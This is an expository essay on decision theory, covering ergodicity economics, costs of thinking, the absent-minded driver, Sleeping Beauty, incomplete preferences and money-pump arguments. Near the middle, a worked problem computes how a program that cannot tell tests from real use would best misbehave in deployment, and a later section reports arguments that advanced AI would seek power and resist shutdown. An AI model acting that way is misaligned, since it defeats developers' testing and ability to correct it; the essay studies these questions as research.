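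Someone with the utility function u(w) = −e^(−0.005w), where w is wealth in dollars, has the same attitude to a given bet however rich she is. One of Samuelson's bets is as bad for her as losing $1.65 for certain, and 100 of them are as bad as losing $165. If each bet were a hundredth of the size, winning $2 or losing $1, it would be worth 49 cents to her, and 100 of them would be worth $49. Samuelson thought that his colleague really wanted 100 of these smaller bets. Dividing a risk into small independent parts makes it safer, but taking on more risks of the same size increases the total risk.

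The theorem applies only to someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, which is a demanding condition. Someone with logarithmic utility, for example, would refuse the bet only if she had less than $200. The colleague's choices may also have been consistent with expected utility. Suppose each dollar below his present wealth counts 3.5 times as much as a dollar above it. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 350 = −75 to him, two are worth −25, and three are worth about 56, so he would refuse one or two bets but accept three. The theorem doesn't apply to him because he would accept a single bet once he was $100 ahead. Samuelson warned against extending the theorem to such cases, and *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets is both consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

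Samuelson also considered the rule of choosing whichever option will more probably leave you better off, which would justify the colleague directly. This rule can violate transitivity. Suppose bet X gains $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses $100, while bet Z loses $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise gains $100. X probably beats not betting, and not betting probably beats Z. But if the two bets are independent, Z beats X with probability of about 0.74, because X does better only when it gains $1 and Z loses $1.

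The growth rule avoids these cycles. Peters and Adamou define it as choosing the process that will almost certainly leave you richer if you wait long enough. Under the conditions they set out, each process has a single growth rate, so the agent's ranking of them is complete and transitive.

### Whether expected utility ignores time

In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Ole Peters argued that expected utility theory makes "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity" and averages over possible worlds, although a person lives in only one. Peters and Adamou wrote more bluntly that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility".

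Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility ranks options, so nobody has to receive the average. A person can rank a gamble that she will face only once. The proof of the theorem supports them, since it doesn't involve repeating a gamble. Peters and Adamou mainly criticize an older theory, formulated by Laplace, which starts with a utility function of wealth and ignores everything else about the decision.

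Peters and Gell-Mann consider one-time gambles ill-conceived, because every gamble affects what we can do afterwards. Someone who loses her house can't bet it again. But an outcome can include losing the house and everything that follows from it, so their point is a reason to describe outcomes fully and doesn't count against the axioms.

Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which the growth rule goes wrong. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves her with practically nothing. Process B multiplies her wealth by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it divides her wealth by 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ instead. Process B leaves her with $10 million with a probability above 0.999, but A has the higher growth rate, averaging −3 powers of ten per round compared with about −19 for B.

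The growth rule would be right if she had to play a million rounds, because the disaster would then be almost certain, but it is wrong for three rounds, which are too few for long-run growth to matter. Logarithmic utility leads to the same bad choice for three rounds, so the example also counts against an expected utility maximizer with that function. Under logarithmic utility, a billionth of a cent is much better than a billionth of a billionth of a cent, although neither would buy anything. Doctor and colleagues add that people care about what they can spend along the way, as the saver did, and no single growth rate captures that.

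Peters and Adamou have since extended the theory beyond the two kinds of repetition. Suppose wealth x moves continuously and the size of its random swings is b(x). If its average drift satisfies a further condition, maximizing long-run growth is the same as maximizing the expected value of a function u with slope

u′(x) = β/b(x),

where β is a constant. Swings of a fixed size give a straight line, and swings proportional to wealth give the logarithm. Swings proportional to the square root of wealth give the square root. If the swings get smaller as wealth grows, u curves upward, so it pays to take risks to become rich and then stay rich. What looks like a taste for risk may therefore come from someone's circumstances.

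This leads to the testable prediction that the utility function that fits a person's choices should change when the way bets repeat changes. In an experiment by Meder and colleagues, people started with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles that added to or subtracted from their money, and 312 between gambles that multiplied it. They were more averse to risk when the gambles multiplied their money. Peters and Adamou count this as evidence for their theory. Doctor and colleagues object that only ten of the 312 rounds in each part counted, and that the experimenters replaced results that would have left someone with less than nothing or more than about $560. People received only the final amount, so an analysis should apply utility to that amount instead of to each round. Doctor and colleagues also suggest that the multiplied amounts were harder to work out, which would make people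 who dislike unknown odds more cautious. This explanation came after the results, whereas the growth theory predicted the direction of the change. But ten rounds with a limit on winnings are a poor test of long-run growth.

The growth rule conflicts with the assumption that only a gamble's outcomes and their odds matter, because the rule values the same gamble differently depending on how it will repeat. If we describe each option by the odds of final wealth after all the rounds, the two ways of repeating the coin flip become different lotteries and the conflict disappears. The rule still conflicts with continuity. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who follows the rule would refuse any bet with any chance of losing everything. Ross objects that maximizing growth amounts to calling every utility function except the logarithm irrational.

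### Choices too close to call

MacIver's other main objection is that the theorem ignores the effort of making a decision. To find that the mountains are worth exactly 0.7 to her, the traveller would have to distinguish a 0.7 chance of the seaside from a 0.70001 chance. People can measure only to a finite precision, and knowing the probabilities perfectly wouldn't solve the problem.

He gives an example based on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose two gambles have the same best and worst outcomes, and each gamble's probability of winning depends on a different program. The digits of that probability are 0 until the program stops and 1 from then on. The gamble whose program stops first is better, but if neither program ever stops, the gambles are equally good. An agent that could always tell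 which gamble is better, or that they are equal, would need answers that no general procedure can give.

The theorem can still be true of such an agent's preferences, because it doesn't depend on how the agent works them out. Mistakes also matter little when options are this close. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin observed that the more alike two options are, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. MacIver thinks that a sensible agent should choose more or less at random when options are nearly equal. The choice should become more predictable as the difference grows, so at some intermediate difference the agent will choose one option about 60% of the time.

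This drops the assumption that an agent with a preference always acts on it. The axioms may still describe the options the agent chooses more often than not. MacIver accepts that people come close to maximizing some utility function in small, familiar settings with strong incentives, but expects their choices even there to be more random near the boundary than the theorem suggests.

### A price on thinking

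Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, turn the cost of thinking into a formula. Let q(a) be the probability that an agent would choose option a without thinking about it. Thinking changes these probabilities to P(a). The agent chooses P to maximize

Σₐ P(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σₐ P(a) ln[P(a)/q(a)].

The first part is expected utility. The sum in the second part measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and 1/β is the price of each unit of that movement. They call the whole expression free energy, after a similar quantity in physics. As *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) sets out, the best probabilities are

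P(a) = q(a)e^(βU(a)) / Σ_b q(b)e^(βU(b)).

If β is zero, thinking takes too much effort to be worthwhile, so the agent keeps to its default. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

Suppose the gambler with two pulls considers only the plan worth 1.05 and the plan to play safe twice, worth 1.00. Without thinking, she would choose each half the time. If β is 8, the probability that she chooses the better plan is

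e^(8 × 1.05) / (e^(8 × 1.05) + e^(8 × 1.00)) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60,

which is MacIver's 60%. If she has just lost on the risky arm, the difference is larger, 0.5 against 0.227, and the formula gives her a 90% chance of choosing the safe arm.

Making sure she chose the better plan would cost her (ln 2)/8, or about 0.087, but could gain her only 0.05. Net of costs, always choosing the better plan is worth 0.963, tossing a coin 1.025, and choosing the better plan 60% of the time 1.0275.

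She therefore values a mixture of two plans more highly than either plan, which violates independence. Unlike the mother with one treat, she randomizes to save effort. This reason is also harder to write into the outcome, because her effort depends on whether she had a 60% or a 100% chance of choosing a plan, while the result of the plan, once chosen, does not. She would pay up to 0.0225 for someone to remove the worse plan, because she would then get 1.05 without thinking.

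Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure that lets the agent choose without computing the formula. The agent picks an option at random according to its defaults, looks at the option's utility, and accepts it with a probability that is higher for better options. If it rejects the option, it tries another. The gambler can reach her 60% chance of choosing the better plan by always accepting that plan when it comes up and accepting the worse one with probability e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. If the same plan can come up again, she looks at 1.2 plans on average. In their simulation with a million options, a bounded agent could settle for a good one without inspecting them all. The number it inspected depended on how selective it was and how the utilities were distributed, and hardly at all on the number of options.

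The procedure reduces the effort of searching but assumes that the agent knows the utility of any option it looks at. It therefore doesn't help with MacIver's two programs, where the difficulty is comparing two options the agent has already found.

*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) extends the formula to decision trees, where β can differ from one point to the next. At a chance event with known odds, the value becomes (1/β) ln E[e^(βU)], which approaches the ordinary average as β approaches zero. A negative β gives more weight to bad results, and as β falls toward negative infinity, the agent considers only the worst case. A fair coin that pays 1 or nothing is worth 0.5 at β = 0 and about 0.28 at β = −2. If β is the same at every chance event, the agent still satisfies independence for lotteries, with −e^(βU) as its utility function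 when β is negative. If β differs between events, the agent may care how many steps a gamble has, which violates reduction, as the Kreps–Porteus agent does.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats the formula as an observer's description, so the agent doesn't have to decide how much to think, and then how much to think about that decision. The agent runs out of time or effort, and its interrupted planning looks as if it were maximizing free energy. But the observer then has to infer q and β from behaviour, and any single set of choice probabilities fits the formula if q is set equal to those probabilities and β to zero. To test the theory, the observer has to estimate q and β from some choices and use them to predict others. An observer who knows the gambler's utilities and has seen her choose the better plan 60% of the time should expect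 her to leave the risky arm after a loss about 90% of the time.

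## A driver who cannot tell which junction he has reached

To follow her plan, the gambler with two slot machines has to remember whether her first pull won. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who can't remember whether he has made a choice. He is sitting in a bar, planning his midnight trip. To get home, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second junction. Leaving at the first takes him into a disastrous area, and if he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel. In the bar, he already knows all this, and he also knows that the junctions look alike and that he won't remember having passed one.

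The disastrous area has a utility of 0, the motel 1 and home 4. The driver's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms.

### The best plan

The driver can't plan to continue at the first junction and leave at the second, because he won't know which is which. But he can let chance decide at each junction. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected utility is

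4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

| Plan | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss one coin in the bar to choose between these | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Toss a new coin at each junction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
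| Continue with probability 2/3 at each junction | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |

Tossing a coin in the bar never gets him home, because he then does the same thing at both junctions. The toss is worth a weighted average of 0 and 1, so never more than 1. No agent that satisfies the axioms gains by choosing between whole plans at random. Randomizing at each junction gives the driver a chance of getting home, which neither fixed plan does, so unlike the mother with one treat, he doesn't violate independence by preferring it.

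The theorem requires him to rank every lottery over the three outcomes, including the one that gets him home for certain, but he can choose only among those with probabilities 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p². Most mixtures of two such lotteries are not available to him. To get the half-half mixture of the disastrous area and the motel, for example, he would have to toss a coin in the bar and remember the result on the highway.

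### Perfect recall

In 1953, the mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced perfect recall, a condition that the driver fails to meet. An agent has perfect recall if, whenever it has to choose, it remembers every situation in which it has already chosen and what it did there. Game theorists group choice points that the agent cannot tell apart into an information set. Perfect recall requires every point in the set to have the same history of earlier information sets and actions. The driver's junctions are in the same set, but he has made no choices before the first and one before the second.

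Not knowing something is different from forgetting it. A card player who can't see her opponent's hand has perfect recall if she remembers everything she has seen and done. Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's kind of forgetting absentmindedness, meaning the agent can pass through the same information set more than once without knowing it.

In 1957, J. R. Isbell showed that randomizing at choice points can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absentminded. For any other agent, each information set comes up at most once, so expected utility changes in a straight line as the agent shifts probability from one action to another. Taking one of the two actions with certainty is therefore always at least as good as mixing them. The driver can use the same probability p twice on one trip, which is why his expected utility contains p² and peaks between 0 and 1.

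### A change of mind at the junction

Suppose first that the driver has no way to randomize. His best plan is to continue, which is worth 1. Under this plan he passes both junctions on every trip, so when he reaches one, he gives each a probability of ½. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to leave. But if he leaves at any junction he reaches, this must be the first one, and he should continue.

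The conflict remains if he can randomize. With his best plan, he reaches the first junction on all of 300 trips and the second on 200 of them. Three fifths of the junctions he sees are therefore first ones, so he believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders p and assumes that his choice will apply here and at any later junction. The rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first junction and 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p if he is at the second. On average, that makes

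0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest, at 1.8, when p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. He therefore wants to continue with probability only 1/3. He isn't dynamically consistent, although his tastes are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. As Battigalli (1997) notes, this differs from Strotz's cases, where plans fail because preferences change.

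If the driver used p = 1/3 at every junction, his trips would be worth only 1 on average. He would also reach the second junction less often, so his probability of being at the first would have to rise to ¾, and he would then prefer p = ½. The only value he would not want to change is p = 4/9, which makes a trip worth about 1.19 on average, as judged from the bar.

Even his valuation of the best plan changes on the road. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed that in the bar he would think 4/3 a fair price for the trip, but at a junction he would refuse to sell it for that, because it then seems to be worth 1.6. His chance of reaching the disastrous area falls from 1/3 to 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, because trips that reach both junctions count twice. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that these changes don't depend on the driver making choices. It describes a passenger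 in a car that exits or continues by chance, and concludes that absentmindedness can change probabilities without any new information.

### Controlling only this junction

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the junction where he is. He knows he will reason the same way at the other junction, but his current decision can't change what he does there, so he should treat his probability of continuing there as fixed at 2/3.

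He then has no reason to change his plan of continuing with probability 2/3, because leaving and continuing have the same expected payoff. If he leaves, he expects 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first junction, he has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of ending up at the motel, which is worth 2 on average. If he continues from the second, he reaches the motel, which is worth 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well.

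No other probability passes this test. If he continues with probability q at the other junction, he should believe that this is the first with probability 1/(1 + q). Leaving is then worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). Continuing minus leaving is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), so he prefers to continue if q is below 2/3 and to leave if it is above. Multiplying this difference by 1 + q, the average number of junctions he reaches on a trip, gives 4 − 6q. This is the slope of the curve he maximized in the bar, so the same probability solves both problems.

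Because he is indifferent, however, he has no reason to choose 2/3 either. He is just as happy to leave for certain, but if he broke every tie that way, he would always end up in the disastrous area. The reply also works only if he can randomize. If he can't, he still prefers leaving, worth 2, to continuing, worth 1, even when he takes his action at the other junction as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, and see no reason why a rational person must have a coin or a die.

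*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) responds to the main argument of Aumann and his co-authors, who had said that controlling the other junction would take wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should believe that a change of mind now is a single event that tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. The answer may depend on whether the same person chooses at both junctions. Isbell thought of the forgetful agent as an organization whose members share the same interests but can't communicate. If different members choose at the two junctions, each clearly controls only one. But if one person applies the same rule at both, it is harder to see how he could change his mind at only one.

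Itzhak Gilboa proposed modelling the driver as two people who are equally likely to reach the first junction. If both continue with probability 2/3, neither gains by changing strategy alone. The same is true if one always leaves and the other always continues, which gets them home half the time and has an expected payoff of 2. The driver can't do this, because he doesn't know which of the two people he is.

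People who forget without being absentminded can have a similar problem. Suppose a woman sees a coin land and can then stop with a prize worth 2 or go on to pick a box. The left box is worth 3 after heads, the right box is worth 4 after tails, and either box is otherwise worth nothing. By the time she picks, she has forgotten how the coin landed. Her best plan is to stop after heads and pick the right box after tails, which is worth 3 on average. But once she sees heads, she would rather pick the left box. Battigalli argues that she can't plan this switch at that point, because she won't know later that she has departed from her original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it depends on what she forgets. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell it when to fire. Likewise, she may forget that the coin landed heads but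 remember that she decided to pick the left box.

### Assigning the belief

The probability of 0.6 comes from counting how often the driver reaches each junction. Piccione and Rubinstein adopt this rule but also find a second rule reasonable. The second rule divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the junctions on that trip. With p = 2/3, the driver leaves at the first junction with probability 1/3 and passes it with probability 2/3. He therefore believes that he is at the first junction with probability 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3. If he controls only the current junction, leaving is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so he no longer wants to follow the best plan.

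The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first time. The problem is what probability she should give heads when she wakes. Counting awakenings gives 1/3, which philosophers call thirding, and keeping the coin's original probability gives 1/2, which they call halving.

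Piccione and Rubinstein use bets to show a danger of halving. In a version of their example, each time the woman wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If she gives heads a probability of ½, she accepts. But on tails she wakes twice and loses both bets, so she either gains $1.10 or loses $2, an average loss of 45 cents. They call this a sort of money pump, although she isn't certain to lose.

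She avoids the loss if she assumes that accepting once means accepting every time. She then values the bet at ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −0.45 and refuses. A thirder who makes this assumption counts the second awakening twice. If the bet wins $3 on heads and loses $1 at each awakening on tails, accepting it is worth 50 cents on average, but the thirder values it at 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3 and refuses. So whether a belief leads to good choices depends on what the agent thinks it controls.

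*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on work that pairs thirding with causal decision theory and halving with evidential decision theory. In causal decision theory, the agent changes only its present action, as Aumann and colleagues recommend. In evidential decision theory, the agent treats its present choice as evidence of what it does at every indistinguishable choice point, past or future. The table shows which probabilities of continuing the driver would not want to change.

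| Belief | What his choice settles | Stable probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | This junction | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Thirding, fixed before he reconsiders | This junction and any later one | 0.444 | 1.185 |
| Thirding, recalculated for each choice | Every junction, past or future | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Halving, divided equally within each trip | This junction | 0.743 | 1.316 |
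| Halving | Every junction, past or future | 0.667 | 1.333 |

### Judging the plan or the choice

Both pairings keep the driver to his best plan, but they don't determine whether rationality applies to the plan or to the choice at the junction. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, judge the plan and assume that players commit to strategies before the game starts. Gilboa's analysis has no planning stage. Piccione and Rubinstein say that the driver obviously ought to commit to the best plan, but they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. They also suggest that expected utility may not apply at the junction. In Savage's theory, the states of the world do not depend on what the agent does, but the driver reaches the second junction only if he continues at the first.

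Aumann and his co-authors hold that what is best at the planning stage is also best at the moment of action. But a choice that is best at the moment of action may not be part of the best plan. Suppose someone sets a lock to code A or code B in the morning and must open it in the evening, after forgetting which code she chose. Opening it is worth 2 with code A and 1 with code B, because A also unlocks a second drawer. If she plans to use B both times, changing only the morning's choice or only the evening's leaves the lock shut. Each choice is therefore best given the other, even though using A both times would be better. To switch to A, she has to plan both choices together.

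Tewolde and colleagues show that the best plan always passes the evidential test, and that any plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. A plan can pass the causal test but fail the evidential one or, like code B, pass both without being the best.

### Finding the best plan

The three standards also differ in how hard they are to meet. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find a single agent's best plan in time that grows only moderately with the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every case. Tewolde and colleagues show that the plans that pass the causal test are exactly those that satisfy the standard slope conditions for a maximum. For the driver, the condition is 4 − 6p = 0. A computer can therefore look for such a plan by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the probabilities in whichever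 direction raises expected utility. Finding such a plan to high precision is probably still hard in the worst case, but it is easier than finding the best plan unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

The causal test also extends to games with several players. Ordinary equilibria may not exist when players forget, but *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) shows that equilibria based on this test always exist. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how hard it is to find ordinary, causal and evidential equilibria.

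These researchers are interested in machines that lack memory by design. A medical system may have to delete what it learned about people it rejected as blood donors. Copies of one program may run on many phones that can't communicate. Developers may test a program in simulations that it can't tell from real use, which works only if it doesn't remember earlier tests.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, include such tests in a set of 61 decision problems. Suppose a program gets 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well there, but nothing if it misbehaves in a test. The developers run a first test with probability 0.8 and, if the program passes, a second with probability 0.8. If the program behaves well with probability g each time, its expected utility is

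(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth 2, but it passes the causal test because a program that takes its other choices as fixed gets 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 from behaving well once, and 2 from misbehaving. Always misbehaving fails the evidential test because the program can do better by changing its behaviour on every occasion at once.

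A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28% of the 61 problems, all of them with smaller trees. Methods that look for plans passing the causal test handled trees with millions of points. Regret matching, a family of methods that give more probability to actions that would have done better so far, was often many times faster than ordinary gradient ascent.

The faster methods found an optimal plan in every problem for which Tewolde and colleagues list a known optimum. But these problems are mostly small, because they are the ones the solver could finish. On three random problems it did not finish, the solver had already found plans worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69, while six of the faster methods typically reached no more than 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradient ascent and regret matching both settle on a plan that can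 be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

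## An agent that cannot rank two options and is offered trades

The driver can't follow a good plan because he forgets which junction he has passed. Memory also matters to an agent that can't rank two of its options, because a series of trades can leave it with something worse than it started with if it ignores what it has already given up. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude from this that a rational or highly capable agent must satisfy completeness, the axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted.

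### Gaps and ties

Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg (A) or her long-lost wedding album (B), and prefers neither to the other. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other, and has a preferential gap if she finds neither at least as good as the other. The completeness axiom allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps.

Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses a small improvement to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If she were indifferent between two pots that each held ten dollar bills, adding an eleventh bill to either pot would make her prefer that pot. If adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it to the album, she has a gap. She will still pick something if she has to, and over many choices she might pick each option half the time, as an indifferent person might, so the difference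 shows only when one of the options is changed slightly.

This test assumes transitivity. If she is indifferent between the egg and the album, and prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, transitivity implies that she prefers the egg with a dollar to the album. Someone who lacks this preference either has a gap in her preferences or is indifferent in a way that violates transitivity. For example, a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that the improvement test is one of three similar arguments and works out which rationality conditions each needs to reveal incompleteness. It concludes that the arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

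Economists often have only totals, such as each candidate's vote count, and can't run the test on individuals. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each alternative an upper and a lower utility, so that a person may be unable to compare two of them. The totals then narrow down how these utilities could be distributed among people. With a suitable instrumental variable, roughly an outside factor unrelated to people's tastes, the data can also rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. Beresteanu and Rigotti applied their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

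### A dollar lost in two swaps

Suppose the woman owns the egg. A dealer offers her the album for it, and if she accepts, he will then offer to return the egg in exchange for the album plus $1. She prefers the egg (A) to the egg less a dollar (A-minus), but she cannot rank the album against either.

| What she does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Refuses the first swap | A, the egg |
| Accepts the first and refuses the second | B, the album |
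| Accepts both | A-minus, the egg less $1 |

She may accept the offer to swap the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg. She may then accept the offer to pay a dollar and swap the album back for the egg, since she doesn't prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less. She ends up with the egg she started with and is a dollar poorer. This can happen even if she knew about both offers from the beginning. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this series of trades in 1997.

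An indifferent owner would refuse the second swap, because the album would be as good to her as the egg and therefore better than the egg less a dollar. An owner who cannot rank the two can also lose more than a dollar. If the dealer charges $1 for every swap, each choice is between keeping one item and taking the other for $1, however much she has already paid, so she may never be able to rank the options. If she accepts 300 swaps, she will have her egg back and be $300 poorer.

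### What a money-pump argument assumes

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness, transitivity and independence with arguments of this kind. In his opening example, a university dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (A). She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), but she prefers C to A. She bribes the dean with $20 to change A to C, another $20 to change C to B, and another $20 to change B back to A, so she ends up paying $60 for the contract she started with.

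This version isn't convincing if the dean knows something she doesn't, because anyone can lose to a better-informed trader. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can also work backward. She sees that after accepting B she would pay to return to A, so the second trade would leave her with A and $60 less. She prefers to stop at C.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent can first take A and pay $20. If she refuses, she can take B, and if she refuses that too, she can choose between C and A. She foresees that she would choose C at the last step, so at the second step she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Her first choice is therefore between A less $20 and B, and she takes A less $20 if she prefers A to B by more than $20. Although she foresees her later choices correctly, she pays $20 for a contract she could have had for nothing by refusing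 the first two offers and choosing A at the last step.

A money-pump argument shows that an otherwise rational agent with certain preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free. To conclude that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson assumes that they stay the same, that the agent knows the offers in advance, and that anyone who prefers one option to another would give up at least some small amount to get the preferred option. He also assumes what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, a form of consequentialism in which whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.

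The dean's victim prefers each step she takes, so her preferences force her to lose, whereas the egg's owner could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. Gustafsson argues that the owner's first swap is nevertheless irrational. By Decision-Tree Separability, the second swap, taking the egg less a dollar instead of the album, can't be irrational, because the original egg is no longer available. But the two swaps together are irrational, so if every irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice, the first swap must be irrational. The owner should therefore keep the egg whenever the alternative is to go on to a choice between the album and the egg less a dollar. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a pump that does force an agent with gaps to lose.

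A commenter on Thornley's post found the requirement too cautious. Suppose someone with a gap between apples and bananas can take a banana now or go on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Under the requirement, she must take the banana now, because otherwise she might pick the worse one. But she could go on and pick the apple, and she doesn't prefer the banana to the apple. The requirement would make sense if she were indifferent between the apple and the better banana, since even a small risk of picking the worse banana would then be a reason to take the better one now.

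### The coherence-theorem dispute

Some writers on AI safety use the money pump to argue that highly advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximizer. They claim that theorems show an agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility, and that highly advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Many of these writers add that such a system would probably seek power and resist being shut down. Thornley traces the claim about theorems to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro and argues that no such theorem exists.

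| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Agents that satisfy the four axioms, and no others, maximize expected utility | Does not mention losses |
| Savage's theorem | The same for his axioms, with probabilities derived from preferences | Does not mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Restrict beliefs, not preferences |
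| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Covers neither losses nor preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The VNM theorem assumes nothing about trading, but the claim that an agent will lose out if it violates the axioms requires money-pump arguments, which depend on premises like Gustafsson's. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without losing out, those arguments don't apply to it either.

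Oliver Habryka called the title of the post plainly wrong. He said that one could equally claim there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since their assumptions sometimes fail. Thornley replied that people could use the phrase "coherence theorem" however they liked, but the argument would still lack the theorem it needs. Habryka also thought it trivially easy to imagine a powerful AI that violates the axioms in one situation that never arises. Thornley argues for the stronger claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not lose in any situation.

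### A rule for avoiding the loss

Thornley's rule for such an agent is never to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. When the owner swaps her egg for the album, she turns down the egg. The second swap would give her the egg minus a dollar, which she likes less than the egg, so she refuses it and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

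To show that the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference, Thornley assumes that strict preference is transitive and that the agent knows the offers and can reason backward from the last choice. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could require it to act against a preference only if it preferred X to Y, so that the rule forced it to take Z, and also preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, it would then prefer X to both Y and Z. But it could have foreseen this, so it would have taken X instead of going on.

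One commenter found a case in which the rule leads to a bad choice. Suppose the woman prefers a ticket with a 90% chance of $100 to a sure $50, so she turns down the $50. The ticket loses, and someone then offers her $49. She likes $49 less than the $50 she turned down, so under the rule she must refuse it and end up with nothing. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since she turned the option down.

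Read literally, this restriction would leave her unprotected if the dealer tossed a coin between the two swaps. The commenter's own proposal works better. She should first reject any option that she ranks below another she still has, and use the rule only to choose among the rest. She then takes the $49 because she prefers it to nothing. Her preferences don't settle whether to accept the egg less a dollar, so she follows the rule and refuses it.

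### Two owners of the same album

The rule makes choices depend on the past. Suppose one woman traded the egg for her album and another inherited an identical one. They have the same preferences, and the dealer offers each the egg in exchange for her album and a dollar. The first must refuse, but the second may accept because she never turned down the egg. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, since both women face the same options.

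Someone who accepts that principle will think the rule irrational, but the principle is harder to defend as a prediction about what machines will do. Thornley thinks an AI with gaps in its preferences has a good reason to violate the principle, because the rule prevents losses without overriding any preference. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the principle more generally, arguing that an agent that knows about the money pump can refuse a trade.

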